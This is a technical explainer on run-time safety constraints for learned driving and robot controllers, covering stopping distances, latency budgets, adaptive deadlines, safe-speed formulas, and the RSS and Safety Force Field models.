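# Run-time safety constraints for learned perception-to-action control when detection is uncertain

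## What a per-frame time budget does and does not show

A learned perception-to-action system, such as a self-driving car, warehouse robot or drone, uses a trained neural network to turn sensor data into movement. It works in a repeated cycle called the perception-to-action loop. A camera or other sensor captures the scene, a computer turns the data into a steering, braking or motor command, and the command moves the machine, which changes the scene the sensor captures next. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, describe the cycle as sense, compute and actuate. The computer has to process new data as fast as the sensor produces it, and engineers usually check this first. The check is worth making, but a car can pass it on every frame and still have too little road left to stop.

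### Two ways to build the loop

For more than two decades, most developers divided the computing into modules. A detector finds vehicles and people in the image, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit this design with giving each module a clear objective and making failures fairly easy to trace. The design is weak where the modules connect, because a team may tune its detector to a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and the planner works from a summary that omits much of the original image. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) adds that errors in one module propagate into the next.

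In an end-to-end system, developers train the whole path from sensor data to driving output towards one goal, the driving itself. The output may be steering and throttle commands or a trajectory that a conventional controller follows. Carmakers are moving towards such systems. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists joint ventures between Rivian and Volkswagen and between Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA, with plans to begin putting them into passenger cars in 2026. Guan and colleagues point out that many end-to-end systems still keep internal maps or lists of objects, and count as end-to-end because developers train those parts together with the planning.

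A car needs the same length of road to stop whether it uses a modular system or a network that outputs only a steering angle and a brake pressure. The difference that matters for safety is what an engineer can read out of the system. A modular system produces a list of objects with positions, so a few lines of ordinary code can find the distance to the nearest one. The network doesn't provide that distance, so it has to come from another source.

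### The example car and its stopping distance

An imaginary car has a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, or one every 33 ms. That interval is its frame budget, the fixed time allowed for processing one frame. The car's network takes 25 ms per frame, leaving 8 ms to spare.

Its reaction time, from when an obstacle becomes visible to the sensor until the brakes reach full force, is 0.5 s. That is twenty times as long as the network takes, because the camera, the wait for repeated detections and the brakes all add delay. Real hardware shows a similar gap. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) reports that a warning system at road junctions takes 30.1 ms for processing, while the camera alone takes 50 to 100 ms at 30 frames a second.

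Braking capability is the deceleration a car can achieve at a given moment, which depends on its tyres, load and brakes and on the road's surface and slope. The example car can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one. Its detector finds stopped cars reliably out to 80 m by day and 50 m at night, but may miss them beyond those ranges.

The stopping distance follows from these figures. Write v for the car's speed, t for its reaction time and b for its braking capability. During the reaction time the car keeps its speed and covers v·t. It then loses b metres per second of speed every second, so it comes to rest after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, and multiplying the two gives a braking distance of v²/(2b). Altogether:

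d = v·t + v²/(2b)

The stopping distance is speed times reaction time, plus speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. This formula is slightly simplified, since real brakes build up force gradually and grip varies along the road. Even with these effects, doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

| Speed | Road | Network time per frame | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
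|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | dry | 25 ms of 33 ms | 7.5 m | 18.8 m | 26 m |
| 15 m/s | wet | 25 ms of 33 ms | 7.5 m | 37.5 m | 45 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | dry | 25 ms of 33 ms | 15 m | 75 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | wet | 25 ms of 33 ms | 15 m | 150 m | 165 m |

The third column stays constant, while the last grows more than sixfold. At 30 m/s on a dry road in daylight, the example car needs 90 m to stop but reliably detects stopped cars only up to 80 m away. If a stopped car comes into view at 80 m, the example car travels 15 m before full braking, brakes over the remaining 65 m, and hits the stopped car at about 11 m/s. A faster network would hardly help, because even one that took no time would save only 25 ms, or 0.75 m at this speed.

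### On time and still too late

In *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026) produced this kind of failure in a driving simulator. They drove a car, a truck and a motorcycle towards a stationary obstacle about 300 m ahead, each at 20, 40 and 60 mph. The camera ran at 10 frames a second, which gave a budget of 100 ms per frame. The most accurate detector that met this budget on an on-board computer took 95 ms, yet at both 40 and 60 mph the vehicles that relied on it often stopped close to the obstacle or inside the zone they had marked as unsafe.

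They compared it with a larger detector on a remote server, which needed 29 ms plus a median 22 ms for the network connection. The vehicles using the server stopped with more room, mostly because of better detection. The server saved roughly 44 ms, in which a vehicle at 60 mph covers about 1.2 m, while the larger model detected obstacles almost 20 m earlier. The usual accuracy figure gave little indication of this advantage, since the two detectors scored 54.7 and 51.5 out of 100 on a standard image collection.

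Another run by Sharma and colleagues isolates the effect of the vehicle. They lengthened the connection delay to between 55 and 65 ms, which still kept the server's total under 100 ms. The vehicles kept adequate room at low speeds, but the truck did not at high speed because it takes longer to slow down. All the runs were simulated, with one kind of stationary hazard at a time, so the distances will not carry over to a real road, though the mechanism follows from the stopping-distance formula alone.

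### Criteria fixed before release, conditions that change on the road

The frame budget, like memory use and average detection accuracy on a test set, is a static deployment criterion, which engineers fix before they release a system. These criteria describe the network and the computer it runs on. Run-time conditions, such as speed, the gap to the next obstacle, grip, visibility and the detector's present error, describe the situation and can change within seconds.

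Static criteria are useful enough that the industry has begun to standardise them. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, present a public benchmark that measures how quickly a computer finishes 99.9% of its driving-perception tasks while keeping at least 99% or 99.9% of a reference model's accuracy, depending on the task. They report strong signs that buyers are adopting the benchmark in requests for quotations from suppliers. At 30 frames a second, however, a computer can meet a 99.9% limit and still be late on one frame in a thousand, or about twice a minute. And because suppliers compare accuracy with a reference model, a network is not penalised for missing a parked lorry that the reference also misses.

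A system that fails such criteria still has a problem. Suppose the example car's network took 40 ms per frame. It would process 25 frames a second while the camera delivered 30. If the computer queued every frame, after twelve seconds the car would be steering by images two seconds old. Dropping frames would stop the queue from growing, but the control loop would run slower than the camera.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the point on a full-size vehicle, using publicly available driving models that each had to turn a camera image into a finished plan within 1.2 s. The two models with the highest benchmark scores missed that deadline, and neither completed any of its five trips along a 143 m route. Three models that met the deadline completed 14 of their 15 trips. However, one of the two models that failed missed the deadline by only 4 ms, which Huang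 and colleagues consider too little to explain its failed trips. The other is better evidence because every plan it produced was late.

Tests on the same vehicle also showed that a good average is weak evidence that a model will drive well. One model had completed all five of its trips. After the team trained it further on local recordings, its error on recordings it had not trained on fell and its delay barely changed, but it drifted out of its lane in both of its next trips on the road.

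Meeting the frame budget is not sufficient for safety, and it may not be necessary for every frame. Xu and colleagues argue that one late result may do no harm while a vehicle is holding a steady course, but a great deal of harm during a sharp correction. They prefer to measure how far late results push the vehicle from its intended path rather than treat every late result as a failure. The time needed per frame also varies. According to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the execution time of driving software depends strongly on how many objects are in the scene, so a single average or worst case rarely gives engineers much to act on. Processing may therefore slow down at a busy junction, where the car most needs a prompt result.

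### When a fixed limit is enough

Sometimes a static limit is enough. Strobel, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate, Low-Latency Visual Perception for Autonomous Racing*, built the vision system of a driverless electric race car that follows tracks marked by traffic cones. They simulated an emergency stop from the car's top speed of 25 m/s and found that at most 350 ms could pass between a cone coming into view and the car acting on it. The rest of the software needed 150 ms, which left 200 ms for vision. They calculated this once, during design. At any lower speed, with the same brakes and the same view ahead, the car has more than 350 ms to act.

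The substitution works when engineers can bound every run-time condition across the operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they design the system for. The example car might carry parts around a fenced yard, with a governor that limits it to 3 m/s. It would stop in 3 m on wet ground and in 6 m on ice, where it decelerates at 1 m/s². Its detector is reliable to 50 m even at night, so a program that compared stopping distance with detection range on every frame would never find the range too short for a stopped vehicle in plain view. The fixed limit depends on the fence as much as on the governor, because if people can step out from behind a stack of crates 2 m ahead, the worst case is no longer 50 m of clear ground and the limit fails.

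A fixed time limit also suits only the speed it was chosen for. Huang and colleagues delayed one model's plans by an extra second, and the vehicle still completed all three trips. With two extra seconds, both trips ended with the safety driver taking over. They concluded that their 1.2 s deadline was stricter than necessary on that route at up to 4 m/s. In 1.2 s, a car travels less than 5 m at 4 m/s but 36 m at 30 m/s, where the same deadline would be reckless.

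On public roads, a single speed limit that is safe in the worst conditions is usually too low to be practical. The example car would have to drive at noon on a dry road at a speed suited to a wet or icy night. To let it drive faster in better conditions, designers have to vary the limit with the conditions, and an onboard system then has to check the limit.

### The general form of a run-time constraint

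A run-time constraint is a condition on the machine's state and commands that a computer checks repeatedly while the machine operates. For a vehicle that must not hit what lies ahead, the general form is short: the distance needed, given present speed, braking and error, must not exceed the distance known to be clear. For a stationary obstacle this becomes

v·t + v²/(2b) + m ≤ d_clear

where m is a safety margin, extra distance that covers error, and d_clear is the distance known to be clear. Traffic law in many US states holds human drivers to much the same rule, under the name "assured clear distance ahead".

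*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m. The robot needs 0.95 m of clearance. If something blocks part of its view and the reliable clearance shrinks to 0.8 m, the system should refuse or change the movement, however confident the network is in it. The paper also subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the measured clearance, so error can enter either the required clearance or the available clearance. A designer must avoid counting the same error twice, or leaving it out of each because the other was assumed to cover it.

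The road is not known to be clear just because the detector reports nothing. Even when its screen shows open road, the example car can treat at most 80 m as clear of stopped cars by day and 50 m at night. Hidden spaces shorten these distances further.

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old who had crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. According to preliminary findings from the US accident investigator, in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph on a dry road in daylight. It braked but still hit the child, who reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected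 the child immediately and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

The investigators had not determined a cause in those findings, and the comparison with a human driver may well be right. If Waymo's account is accurate, neither slow processing nor a missed detection explains the contact, because the child came into view closer than the car could stop. From 17 mph the example car would need about 8.6 m to stop, and only a lower speed before the child appeared would have shortened that distance. Applied strictly, with d_clear ending at the nearest gap between parked vehicles, the constraint would make cars drive very slowly down most residential streets. Designers have to decide openly how much a car should assume about hidden people, because measuring the computer's performance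 cannot determine this.

To put real numbers into the inequality, the builder first measures the reaction time and works out how much delay each situation allows, then calculates the speeds and following distances that the brakes permit. Next, the builder determines how often the detector fails, at what range, and how many metres of margin those failures require. The builder can then enforce the resulting limit by filtering the learned controller's commands or, for an end-to-end network, by adding an independent component that can overrule it. Grip, light and sensors will at some point fall outside what the calculation assumed, so the car also needs a way to detect this and a safe response. Finally, the builder has to test all of it together.

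## Measuring reaction time and setting deadlines that change with the situation

The network takes only 25 ms of the example car's 0.5 s reaction time. To find where the rest goes, an engineer has to trace the car's response to one obstacle from the camera to the brakes.

### Where the half second goes

| Part of the reaction time | Time | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next camera frame | 33 ms | 1.0 m |
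| Inference (the network's processing of one frame) | 25 ms | 0.75 m |
| Four further confirming frames | 133 ms | 4.0 m |
| Tracking, planning and control | 59 ms | 1.8 m |
| Brake build-up | 250 ms | 7.5 m |
| Total | 500 ms | 15 m |

An obstacle may come into view just after the camera has taken a picture, so that it isn't captured until the next frame, a full frame interval later. The network then takes 25 ms to detect it. Detectors sometimes report objects that don't exist, and a car that braked hard for each of them would endanger the traffic behind, so the tracking software waits for five detections before it acts. The four extra frames arrive 33 ms apart, and any missed detection lengthens this wait, called the confirmation delay. Tracking, planning and control take another 59 ms, and a safety filter would add its own computing time at this stage. The brakes account for half of the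 total reaction time.

Cutting inference from 25 to 12 ms would shorten the stopping distance from 30 m/s by only 0.4 m. Acting on the third detection instead of the fifth would save 2 m but would cause more false alarms. Brakes that built up force in half the time would save almost 4 m. Network speed matters more when the network is too slow to process every frame. If it processed only every second frame, the confirming frames would take 267 ms instead of 133, and the car would travel another 4 m before braking.

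### Timing each part

Engineers usually measure reaction time by stamping each image with its time of capture and having every program record when it receives data and when it passes on a result. All the computers involved need a common clock. In *COLA*, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) did this for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They split the time up to the driving decision into the wait for the sensor, the computing time of each program, and "bubbles", in which data sits idle because the next program is busy or not yet due to run. Apollo merged its camera and lidar results only ten times a second, to match the lidar (a laser scanner), so data about an object that only the cameras had seen could wait up to 100 ms to be merged. Timing each program separately would miss that delay. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the same mismatch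 as an open problem in 2026: the operating software schedules small pieces of code, while the time limit that matters for safety applies to the whole chain of programs.

In tests on a real vehicle, one of Huang and colleagues' driving models met the 1.2 s deadline when they counted only inference. When they also counted image input and publishing the plan, the median time over 622 plans was 1.50 s. They concluded that inference time alone is enough to rule a model out, but not to show that it meets the deadline.

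Software records also leave out the delays in the camera and the brakes. A camera needs time to expose and transmit an image. This takes 50 to 100 ms in the junction warning system described earlier, but the example car's figures are based on the assumption that it is negligible. To measure the camera delay, an engineer can flash a light in front of the lens and compare the time of the flash with the arrival time of the first image that shows it. To measure the brake delay, the engineer can command a full stop on a test track and record how the deceleration builds up.

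The brake test should also use commands like those the car will receive in operation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, fitted a model of a simulated car to tests that included a full-brake step, and obtained a brake time constant (the time the brakes take to complete about 63% of a change) of 0.15 s. When they compared the model with the car's behaviour under their own controller, the modelled brakes released too slowly, so they reduced the value to 0.05 s.

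An end-to-end network may have no separate tracking step, so its confirmation delay is hard to measure from timestamps. The engineer can instead replay scenes in which an obstacle appears at a known frame and count the frames until the braking command changes.

### Why the slowest cases matter more than the mean

Liu and colleagues cite measurements from a commercial vehicle driving at 5.6 m/s. With its average computing delay of 164 ms, the vehicle could avoid an obstacle 5 m away. With a delay of 740 ms, from the slow end of the distribution, it needed 8.3 m. If a pedestrian stepped out 6 m ahead, the vehicle could avoid them with the average delay but not with the longer one.

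This is more serious because slow frames do not come at random. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded over 200 hours of driving by Pony.ai test cars and found that the longest processing times typically occurred in heavy traffic and near-accidents. Close, densely packed objects reflect more laser light, which gives the computer more data to process. The delays also accumulated, because the lidar completed a sweep every 100 ms and any sweep that took longer than that to process held up the next. Some overruns lasted for more than a hundred consecutive sweeps, or over ten seconds.

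The parts of the chain also tend to slow down together. In Apollo, heavy traffic lengthened prediction and planning by factors of about 1.5 and 1.8 at the same time. Engineers therefore shouldn't estimate the slowest total by measuring each part separately and assuming the delays are independent. They need to record the total for every frame and take a high percentile from the hardest part of the operating domain, such as busy junctions. A 99.9th percentile over a year of mostly empty motorway could still leave out every slow frame that matters. A delay longer than any seen in testing could also still occur, and Xu and colleagues point out that the caches and pipelines of modern processors make a tight upper bound very difficult to establish.

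*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), which studies end-to-end systems, also reports that driving quality in simulation depended on both the average processing time and how much it varied from frame to frame.

### How much delay a situation allows

Tolerable latency is the longest processing delay that still allows the car to avoid a collision in the present situation. Liu and colleagues estimated it in a simulator by having a car follow another at a gap of 10 m, making the leading car brake suddenly, and increasing the delay in the follower's commands until it crashed. The limit was 621.8 ms at 20 km/h and 411.2 ms at 35 km/h. A shorter gap can reduce the limit more than a higher speed does. When another vehicle cut in 4.7 m ahead of a car doing 25 km/h, the limit was 235.5 ms.

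The stopping-distance formula explains why. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the example car needs 33 m to brake. If a stopped car is 80 m ahead, 47 m are left for reacting, which the example car covers in 2.3 s. At the same speed but with the stopped car 45 m ahead, it has 0.58 s to react, just more than the 0.5 s it needs. At 40 m it has 0.33 s, which is too little however fast the computer is, because confirmation and brake build-up alone take 0.38 s.

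*Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) turned this reasoning into a program that can run while the car drives. For each nearby object, the program uses the object's predicted path and the car's speed and acceleration to test whether the car can react and brake in time. The car passes if, at some future moment, it has covered no more than 90% of the distance to where the object will then be and is travelling at no more than 90% of the object's speed. For a stationary object, the second condition means the car must have stopped. The experiments assumed the car would brake at 4.9 m/s², or at slightly more than its current deceleration if that was higher.

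The assumed reaction time is

t = l + K·(l − l₀)

where l is the processing delay under test, l₀ is the present delay, and K is the number of frames needed for confirmation, which the experiments set to five. A slower frame rate thus counts several times over, because the car also waits longer for each confirming frame.

Zhuyi then searches for the largest tolerable l, starting at 1 s. For each l, it makes up to ten attempts to find a moment when both conditions hold. If it finds none, it shortens l by 33 ms and tries again. The first l for which it finds such a moment is the tolerable latency.

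For the example car at 20 m/s with a stopped car 80 m ahead, the usable distance is 72 m and braking at 4.9 m/s² takes 41 m. The remaining 31 m allow a reaction time of 1.56 s. With a present delay of 33 ms, the search stops at a tolerable latency of about 0.27 s, or just under four frames a second. If the stopped car is only 60 m away, the tolerable latency drops below 0.14 s and the required frame rate roughly doubles. The formula has no term for brake build-up, which would take 5 m of the example car's distance. Its confirmation term falls to zero at the present frame rate, so a builder has to add the normal 133 ms separately.

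A camera usually has several objects in view. Zhuyi takes the smallest tolerable latency among them and inverts it to get the camera's minimum frame rate, so a latency of 167 ms requires six frames a second. If software predicts several possible paths for one object, Zhuyi can combine the results by taking an average or a percentile. The paper calls the maximum the most pessimistic choice, which is right for frame rates but not for latencies, where the smallest value is the strictest.

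Hsiao and colleagues tested the method in nine simulated scenarios with NVIDIA's driving software. They ran the car at fixed rates between 1 and 30 frames a second, ten times at each rate, to find the lowest rate that avoided collisions. The last column of the table gives Zhuyi's highest estimate when the car ran at the default 30 frames a second.

| Scenario | Car's speed | Lowest safe frame rate | Zhuyi's estimate |
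|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle | 20 mph | 2 | 7 |
| The same, faster | 40 mph | 6 | 7 |
| Another car cuts in | 70 mph | under 1 | 7.3 |
| Close cut-in | 60 mph | 3 | 5.3 |
| Close cut-in on a curve | 40 mph | 3 | 5.7 |
| Following a car that brakes to a stop | 70 mph | under 1 | 8 |
| Activity in front and to the right, version 1 | 40 mph | under 1 | 1 |
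| Activity in front and to the right, version 2 | 40 mph | under 1 | 3.1 |
| Activity in front and to one side, version 3 | 60 mph | under 1 | 5.7 |

The most demanding scenario was at 40 mph, with a stationary obstacle. One of the easiest was at 70 mph, because the leading car was 50 m ahead and needed a long distance to stop, which gave the follower more time.

Zhuyi's estimates were always on the safe side in these tests. By these estimates, three cameras needed at most 32 frames a second in total, 36% of the 90 processed by default. This saving is less certain than the safety result because the test software could run all cameras only at a common rate, so no car drove with a fast front camera and slow side cameras.

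The more serious limitation is that Zhuyi accounts only for objects that the car has already detected. Hsiao and colleagues left perception error, hidden areas and undetected objects to future work. On a road that looks empty, no object constrains the search, so it returns its longest delay, 1 s. At 30 m/s the example car would then travel 30 m between frames, even though frequent frames are its only protection against an obstacle it hasn't seen yet. A builder who uses such a method should assume that any unseen stretch of road might hold an obstacle, or set a minimum frame rate.

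### Deadlines that change while the car drives

The scheduler is the software that decides which program runs when. To use a changing deadline, it has to reorganise the computer's work as conditions change. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving*, built an early version that tied the deadline to speed. Their aim was to save electricity by slowing the processor whenever the car had time to spare. They defined the deadline as the time in which a car, accelerating as hard as it can, covers a fixed distance λ:

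deadline = (−v + √(v² + 2λa)) / a

With λ = 20 m and a maximum acceleration a of 2.5 m/s², the deadline for a car at 114 km/h is 617 ms. The longest deadline in the tests, at low speed, was 2,945 ms.

Reorganising the programs at every small change of speed would be impractical, so Yi and colleagues divided this range into 24 modes. Each mode has its own timetable and processor speeds, and meets the shortest deadline within its band. Switching to a longer deadline caused no misses, but when the car sped up and the deadline shrank, programs still running on the old timetable could delay the processing of new sensor data. The designers can calculate the longest extra delay in advance and switch early enough to allow for it. In simulation with recorded driving speeds, the system missed no deadlines and used 46.4% less energy on average than one with a fixed deadline.

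A deadline that depends only on speed doesn't change when another car cuts in, and switching modes at that moment would add delay when the car has the least time to react. Liu and colleagues instead calculated a deadline for each object. When time ran short, their version of Apollo first predicted the movements of obstacles within 20 m, passed those results to the planner, and processed the rest afterwards. They used such shortcuts only in prediction and planning, because one in perception might miss an object. Together with other scheduling changes, this removed about 93% of Apollo's crashes in 329 difficult simulated scenarios and cut its worst delay from 203 to 124 ms. The cars took about 6% longer to reach their destinations.

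Some results will still arrive late, and the designer has to decide beforehand what happens then. Xu and colleagues set out two separate choices. The first is whether the car repeats its last command ("hold") or sets the command to zero while it waits. Holding works well on a straight road, but keeps the car accelerating if its last command was to accelerate. Setting the command to zero during an emergency stop would release the brakes. The second choice is whether the scheduler abandons the late calculation and starts on fresh data, or lets it finish and skips the next one.

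Designers can also limit the pattern of missed deadlines, for instance by requiring at least nine of every ten results to arrive on time, with no two misses in a row. Hsiao and colleagues propose raising an alarm when a camera falls below its required rate. The car would then give that camera more computing time, drop inessential tasks such as entertainment, or activate a backup system.

### Choosing between a faster and a more accurate detector

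A larger network usually detects more but takes longer. Until 2020, researchers mostly reported accuracy and speed separately, which gave no way to weigh one against the other. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) combined them in a single measure that compares, at every moment, the detector's latest finished output with where the objects are at that moment, not where they were in the image it processed. A detector that scored 38.0 out of 100 for accuracy by the usual method scored 6.2 on this measure. Better scheduling, tracking and forecasting of each object's position raised the score to 17.8, and simulating unlimited computing power raised it only to 20.3. A medium-sized network scored best, since a small one missed too many objects and a large one finished too late.

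Later researchers built on both the measure and the forecasting. According to *Bend the Clock* (2026), a series of detectors has since learned to predict where objects will be when the calculation finishes. Forecasting corrects the position of an object the car has already detected, but it can't make the car detect a new one sooner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) introduced accuracy scores that account for delay and the effect on planning. Engineers can use them to decide, for example, whether one extra point of accuracy justifies a delay of 500 ms instead of 100 ms.

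The best choice also varies along a route. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, trained one driving network to work at two image sizes. Smaller images hardly affected lane keeping but made the car miss traffic lights. The car ran 42 red lights when it used small images throughout, and 15 when it used full-size images only near traffic lights. Switching sizes required knowing where the lights were, which a real car could get from a map.

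Extra accuracy doesn't always improve driving, even without any delay. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) compared a detector at low and high image resolution on recorded drives and scored the resulting decisions. High resolution usually changed nothing, but where it did affect the score, it made the decision worse in 34 to 62% of cases, depending on the data and the controller. In one frame, it detected a bus that low resolution had missed but wrongly placed it in the car's path, and the controller braked hard unnecessarily. Using high resolution on every frame didn't reliably improve braking. A selector that knew the outcomes in advance removed 31% of the braking error by using high resolution on at most one frame in five. The study didn't account for detections becoming out of date during slower processing, so the case for always using high resolution is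 even weaker on a moving car.

### What slow perception does to driving

Several groups have delayed the commands of end-to-end driving systems in simulation. In Weng and Yun's tests, the cars completed at least 92% of their routes with delays of up to 100 ms. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the cars completed at most 8% of their routes. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a slower decline for a different system, from a driving score of 75.6 at 100 ms to 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at 1 s. A builder can't take a deadline from another team's system, because the delay a system can tolerate varies this much.

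Both experiments also changed the delay and the command rate together. A car with a 200 ms delay received a new command only five times a second and held the old one in between, so the tests can't show how much of the harm came from old images and how much from infrequent steering corrections.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues separated the rate of perception from the rate of control. They slowed perception from 20 updates a second to as few as five, with a delay of 0.1 s. When the car held each command until the next update, its driving score collapsed at five updates a second. When a small control network kept running 20 times a second, the score barely changed. The network reused the last picture of the surroundings, shifted to allow for the car's movement, and combined it with fresh readings of speed and rotation. Each cycle took under 4 ms on a desktop graphics card. A conventional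 controller running at the same rate on old perception results also stayed close to its normal score, so the benefit came from frequent corrections rather than from the learned controller.

The same separation would be essential for the large general-purpose models that researchers have begun to use to drive cars. In *DrivingBench* (2026), a real Toyota Corolla kept moving while such models computed their next command. The fastest model took a median of 4.9 s to issue a motion command, and the slowest took 22.2 s. At 30 m/s, the example car would cover 147 m in 4.9 s.

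The result from Wang and colleagues doesn't show that five perception updates a second are enough to avoid obstacles, because only 4 of their 52 test routes involved emergency braking and the fast path can't react to anything missing from its last picture. If the example car's perception ran at that rate, up to 200 ms could pass before a new obstacle appeared in a frame, and another 800 ms before four more frames confirmed it. That is 0.83 s longer than at 30 frames a second, and a car moving at 30 m/s travels 25 m in that time. A builder therefore needs one deadline for how often the car corrects its steering and speed, and another for how soon it must notice something new.

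## Calculating a safe speed and following distance

A changing deadline limits the delay allowed at a given speed. A builder can instead start with the example car's reaction time of 0.5 s and calculate how fast the car may drive and how closely it may follow another.

### A safe speed for a stationary obstacle

The highest safe speed is the one at which the stopping distance exactly equals the distance known to be clear. Writing d for that distance gives v·t + v²/(2b) = d, a quadratic equation in v. Its positive solution is

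v = −b·t + √(b²t² + 2bd)

Any safety margin comes off d before the calculation. For the example car, without a margin, the results are:

| Conditions | Distance known to be clear | Braking capability | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry road | 80 m | 6 m/s² | 28.1 m/s (101 km/h) |
| Day, wet road | 80 m | 3 m/s² | 20.5 m/s (74 km/h) |
| Night, dry road | 50 m | 6 m/s² | 21.7 m/s (78 km/h) |
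| Night, wet road | 50 m | 3 m/s² | 15.9 m/s (57 km/h) |

A program should round these speeds down. At 22 m/s on a dry night, the car would need 51 m to stop, but it can rely on only 50 m.

The formula quantifies the older "assured clear distance" rule for human drivers, which at night requires driving slowly enough to stop within the reach of the headlights. The example car must likewise be able to stop within its detector's range, even if a person looking at the same camera image could see further.

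Grip affects the maximum safe speed far more than computing speed does here. In daylight, a wet road lowers the maximum by almost 8 m/s, whereas cutting the reaction time to zero on a dry road would raise it by less than 3 m/s.

b must be the deceleration the car sustains over the whole stop, which can be much lower than its peak deceleration. In a simulated stop from 80 km/h reported in *OSC2Runner* (2026), a car's deceleration peaked at 12 m/s². Using that peak, the formula predicts a braking distance of 20.6 m, but the car took 28.3 m, the same distance as with a constant 8.7 m/s². Part of such a difference comes from the time the brakes take to build up force. The example car's reaction time already includes this delay, so its builder should measure b from the moment the brakes reach full force.

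### Following a moving vehicle

A car behind another moving car needs less room than one approaching a wall, because the car in front also takes some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built this into a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The rule for following sets a minimum gap:

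d_min = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- t is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time, since it may be speeding up when the front car brakes.
- b_min is the least deceleration the rear car will achieve once it brakes.
- b_max is the hardest the front car will brake.

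The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to react and might accelerate at 3 m/s² in that time, and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 m while reacting and reaches 31.5 m/s. Braking from there at 6 m/s² takes another 82.7 m. The front car stops in 56.3 m, so the rear car must start at least 42 m behind. If the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 83 m. The common two-second rule would give 60 m in both cases, which is enough in the first but 23 m too short in the second.

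When the gap falls below d_min, RSS defines the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". During its reaction time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until then. The front car must not brake harder than b_max, but it does not have to get out of the way.

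### Why a car that starts safe stays safe

The argument that these rules prevent rear-end collisions works by induction. The rear car begins at rest with a safe gap. While the gap stays at d_min or more, the cars can't be touching. When the gap first becomes too short, the rear car begins its proper response, and d_min is defined as enough room to complete that response even if the front car brakes at b_max. The rear car therefore avoids a collision until the gap is safe again, or until it has stopped and waited for the gap to open. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too short, so it covers the whole journey.

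This means a program only has to check the present gap and speeds, rather than predict the distant future. It can also check each nearby vehicle separately and apply the strictest limit, because the responses that RSS requires don't conflict. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the proof for driving along a lane.

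The RSS proof shows that the rear car won't hit the car in front, as long as the assumed values hold. A car can still be in a collision under RSS. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car steers into it.

The formula also relies on the rear car braking less hard than the front one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that it can fail when the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car in the worked case could brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula would give a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car would gain about 2.4 m on the front car before its better brakes took effect, and would hit it if they started closer than that. Koopman and colleagues added a check on the gap during braking. *ScenePilot* (2026), a generator of difficult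 test scenarios, also includes this check.

### The Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents NVIDIA's alternative to RSS. It gives every road user a safety procedure, which for a car means braking at least as hard as a set schedule while holding its lane or its present steering. The car's "claimed set" is everywhere it could be, at each moment until it stops, if it brakes at any level between that schedule and its physical limit. Both road users must begin their safety procedures, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap.

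Two example cars driving towards each other at 15 m/s on a dry road each need 18.75 m to brake. Their claimed sets meet when they are 37.5 m apart, and both must be braking by then. When one car follows another, only the rear car has to act, because braking by the front car wouldn't reduce the overlap. The safety argument resembles the one for RSS. A claimed set doesn't grow while a car carries out its safety procedure, so if every car starts its procedure in time, the sets never overlap and the cars never touch.

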